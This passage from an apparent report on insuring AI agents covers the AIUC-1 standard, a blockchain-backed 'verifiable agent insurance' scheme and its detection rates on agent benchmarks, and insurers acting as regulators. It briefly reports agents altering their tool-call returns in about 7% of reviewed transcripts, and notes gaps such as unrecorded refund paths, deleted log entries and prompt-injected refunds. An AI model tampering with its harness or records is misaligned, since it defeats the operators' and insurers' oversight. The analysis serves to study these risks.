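No insurer appears to require a proof of enforced permissions. The closest thing to a testing requirement is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would combine the standard with independent audits and liability insurance priced by how safe the agent is.

Two AIUC-1 controls deal directly with permissions. One, reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, calls for safeguards that restrict an agent's access and actions to its "declared objectives". The other, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires outside experts to evaluate the agent's tool calls at least every three months, including whether it executes unauthorised actions. The standards body BSI audits a company's policies and operational controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team helps the company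 fix gaps and then runs technical tests, which cover prompt injection and unsafe tool calls.

This is much better evidence than a ticked box, but a tester could apparently satisfy the tool-call requirement by prompting the agent and recording what it does. An insurer that wants to rely on the £5,000 limit should ask whether the tester called the refund tool directly, and which version of the harness they used.

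Elsewhere, questionnaires still seem to be the norm. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of AIUC, QBE and the broker Aon, recommend replacing them with continuous assessment and basing prices on test scores and the system's safeguards. They also cite surveys suggesting that insurers are too trusting. In one, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

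### Verifiable Agent Insurance

An agent's supplier could instead back its promises with its own money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Carnegie Mellon University that automatically pays a user if an agent breaks a promise. The paper notes that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 cap the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

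Suppose the retailer rents its refund agent from a supplier, which promises that the agent will never pay more than £100 in one refund.

1. **Promise.** The supplier writes the promise as a rule φ(T; θ), which reads the record T of one session and returns "satisfied" or "violated". The settings θ name the refund tool and the £100 cap. The supplier chooses a payout, p, and deposits a reserve of at least p in escrow, under the control of a program on a blockchain, a public ledger designed to resist alteration. The ledger also stores hashes of the rule and settings, so the supplier can't quietly weaken them.
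2. **Signed trace.** Software in the harness records every tool call, its result and any approval. After each entry it signs a hash of the record so far and sends it to the retailer. It also signs each call before running it, so that the supplier cannot leave a completed call out of the record. The full record stays with the supplier because it may contain private data.
3. **Claim.** If the retailer sees a £900 refund, it files a claim and posts a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The supplier has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the signed hashes and applies the rule.
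4. **Payment.** If the rule was broken, the retailer receives p and gets its bond back. If not, the supplier keeps the bond. If the record is missing or does not match the hashes, the retailer wins.

The last rule gives suppliers a reason to keep their records, whereas in the audit of the fictional email firm, a lost log led to an "undecidable" verdict.

Hua and colleagues tested 16 claims on a live blockchain. In two of them, the supplier had deleted a forbidden action from its records before publishing any hash. Of those two, only the claim that included the user's signed hash succeeded.

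The researchers then tested the rules on recorded runs from three collections of agent tasks. Many agents record a customer's consent only in a conversation, where a simple rule cannot detect it, so the researchers also tried harnesses that recorded approvals and other relevant details as separate, structured entries.

| Tasks | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with structured records |
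|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agents under prompt injection) | 427 | 93.4% | Not tested, so the total reuses 93.4% |
| τ³-bench (airline and shop customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The system also flagged 6.7% of the runs without violations when using the original records, and 7.4% when using the structured ones. The customer-service row is the most relevant to a refund agent, and in that row the system still missed about two in five violations. Many of the missed violations concerned what the agent told customers, but a rule about payment amounts can be checked without interpreting those statements.

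The results depend on uncertain labels. For two of the three collections, a majority vote of three AI models decided which runs contained violations. In a sample of 30 ClawsBench runs, people found five violations and the models found only one of them.

False alarms could be expensive if payment is automatic. Suppose one session in 100 breaks a promise, and users file a claim whenever the rule would uphold it. At the overall rates for structured records, 10,000 sessions would produce about 80 correct payouts and more than 700 mistaken ones. Most false alarms in the tests arose because a user had named an email recipient only in conversation, so a plain cap on refunds should produce fewer of them.

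#### What the system takes on trust

Hua and colleagues assume that the supplier installs their recording software correctly and unmodified at every point where the agent can call a tool or receive permission, but not that the supplier keeps the records honestly afterwards. The signed hashes can therefore reveal that a supplier deleted an entry, but not that it sent refunds through a path the software does not record. To detect those refunds, the retailer would still need attestation or the payment company's statement.

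The agent must also be unable to change its harness, which is not safe to assume for every agent. According to an investigation of a hacking incident cited by Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

#### How it differs from ordinary insurance

The supplier puts up its own money, and the payout is fixed in advance. If p is £100, the retailer gets £100 whether the agent overpaid by £1 or £800. This is closer to a deposit that a builder forfeits for breaking a contract than to ordinary insurance, which pools risk by collecting premiums from many customers and paying for the losses of a few, up to the policy's limit.

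The reserve can also run out. In the researchers' example it holds ten times the payout, so an eleventh successful claim would have to wait until somebody added more money. A fault that affected thousands of sessions would empty it at once. A supplier could also provoke violations in its own sessions and collect the reserve before real users file claims. An insurer would first ask how large the payout and the reserve should be, which Hua and colleagues do not work out.

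An insurer would also need to know who may claim. If the retailer ran the agent itself and its customers could claim, a customer who tricked the agent into a £900 refund could collect the payout as well. Letting customers claim would work better for promises that protect them, such as a promise to email their order details only to the address on file.

Each rule reads the record of a single session. Two £60 refunds on the same order in separate sessions would both pass, unless the refund tool reported the order's running total. The £5,000 daily limit across all customers would need a record that covers every session.

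### Insurers as private regulators

Some writers hope that insurers will do part of a regulator's job. An insurer loses money when a control fails, so it has a reason to demand good controls, and it can change its conditions at the next renewal without waiting for legislation. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. A similar body could write a test of payment limits for many insurers to use.

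The argument is most convincing for losses that are fairly common, moderate in size and easy to measure in money. Excess refunds fit that description, but losses that hit many customers at once do not. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance of losing £15,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling £150,000, and more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all the retailers use the same harness, and the 1% is the chance that someone finds an attack that works on all of them. The average is still £150,000 a year, but one year in 100 costs £15 million. If the attack also disables the daily limit, and each account holds £400,000, that year costs £400 million.

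Because the retailers share software, a single proof of the harness could protect all 1,000 of them, though a mistaken assumption in the proof would expose them all. Models are shared even more widely. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those providers for now. That may keep insurers solvent, but it leaves their customers without cover for some of the largest losses.

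The lack of loss history is a less serious objection where software enforces a limit, because the insurer can calculate the largest loss from that limit. The insurer still has to guess how often losses will happen, and a small insurer that guesses badly may fail when its customers need it.

The weakest assumption in the case is that insurers will inspect. In the pricing example, better evidence was worth £6,930 a year to an insurer that would pay the whole £400,000. If the policy pays no more than £50,000 per incident, the same evidence is worth only £630 a year, which would not pay for several days of reading code. An insurer may also skip inspection because it hopes to cancel the policy if the applicant's statement turns out to be false, as Travelers did. And if it requires a test while a competitor accepts a form, it may lose the customer.

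Insurance can also make the operator less careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as the main obstacle and considers what determines how hard insurers try to overcome it, including the type of risk and market structure. For the most capable AI, it favors a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate over a broad, shallow and permissive one. It also addresses the objection that relying on insurers could crowd out rules governments set in advance.

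Insurers could share the cost of inspection by accepting one audit to a common standard, as Trout and colleagues recommend. If ten insurers whose customers use the same harness each paid £630 a year, they could spend £6,300 a year on checking it. They would still have little reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim, such as an email that misleads a customer into giving up a refund she was owed.
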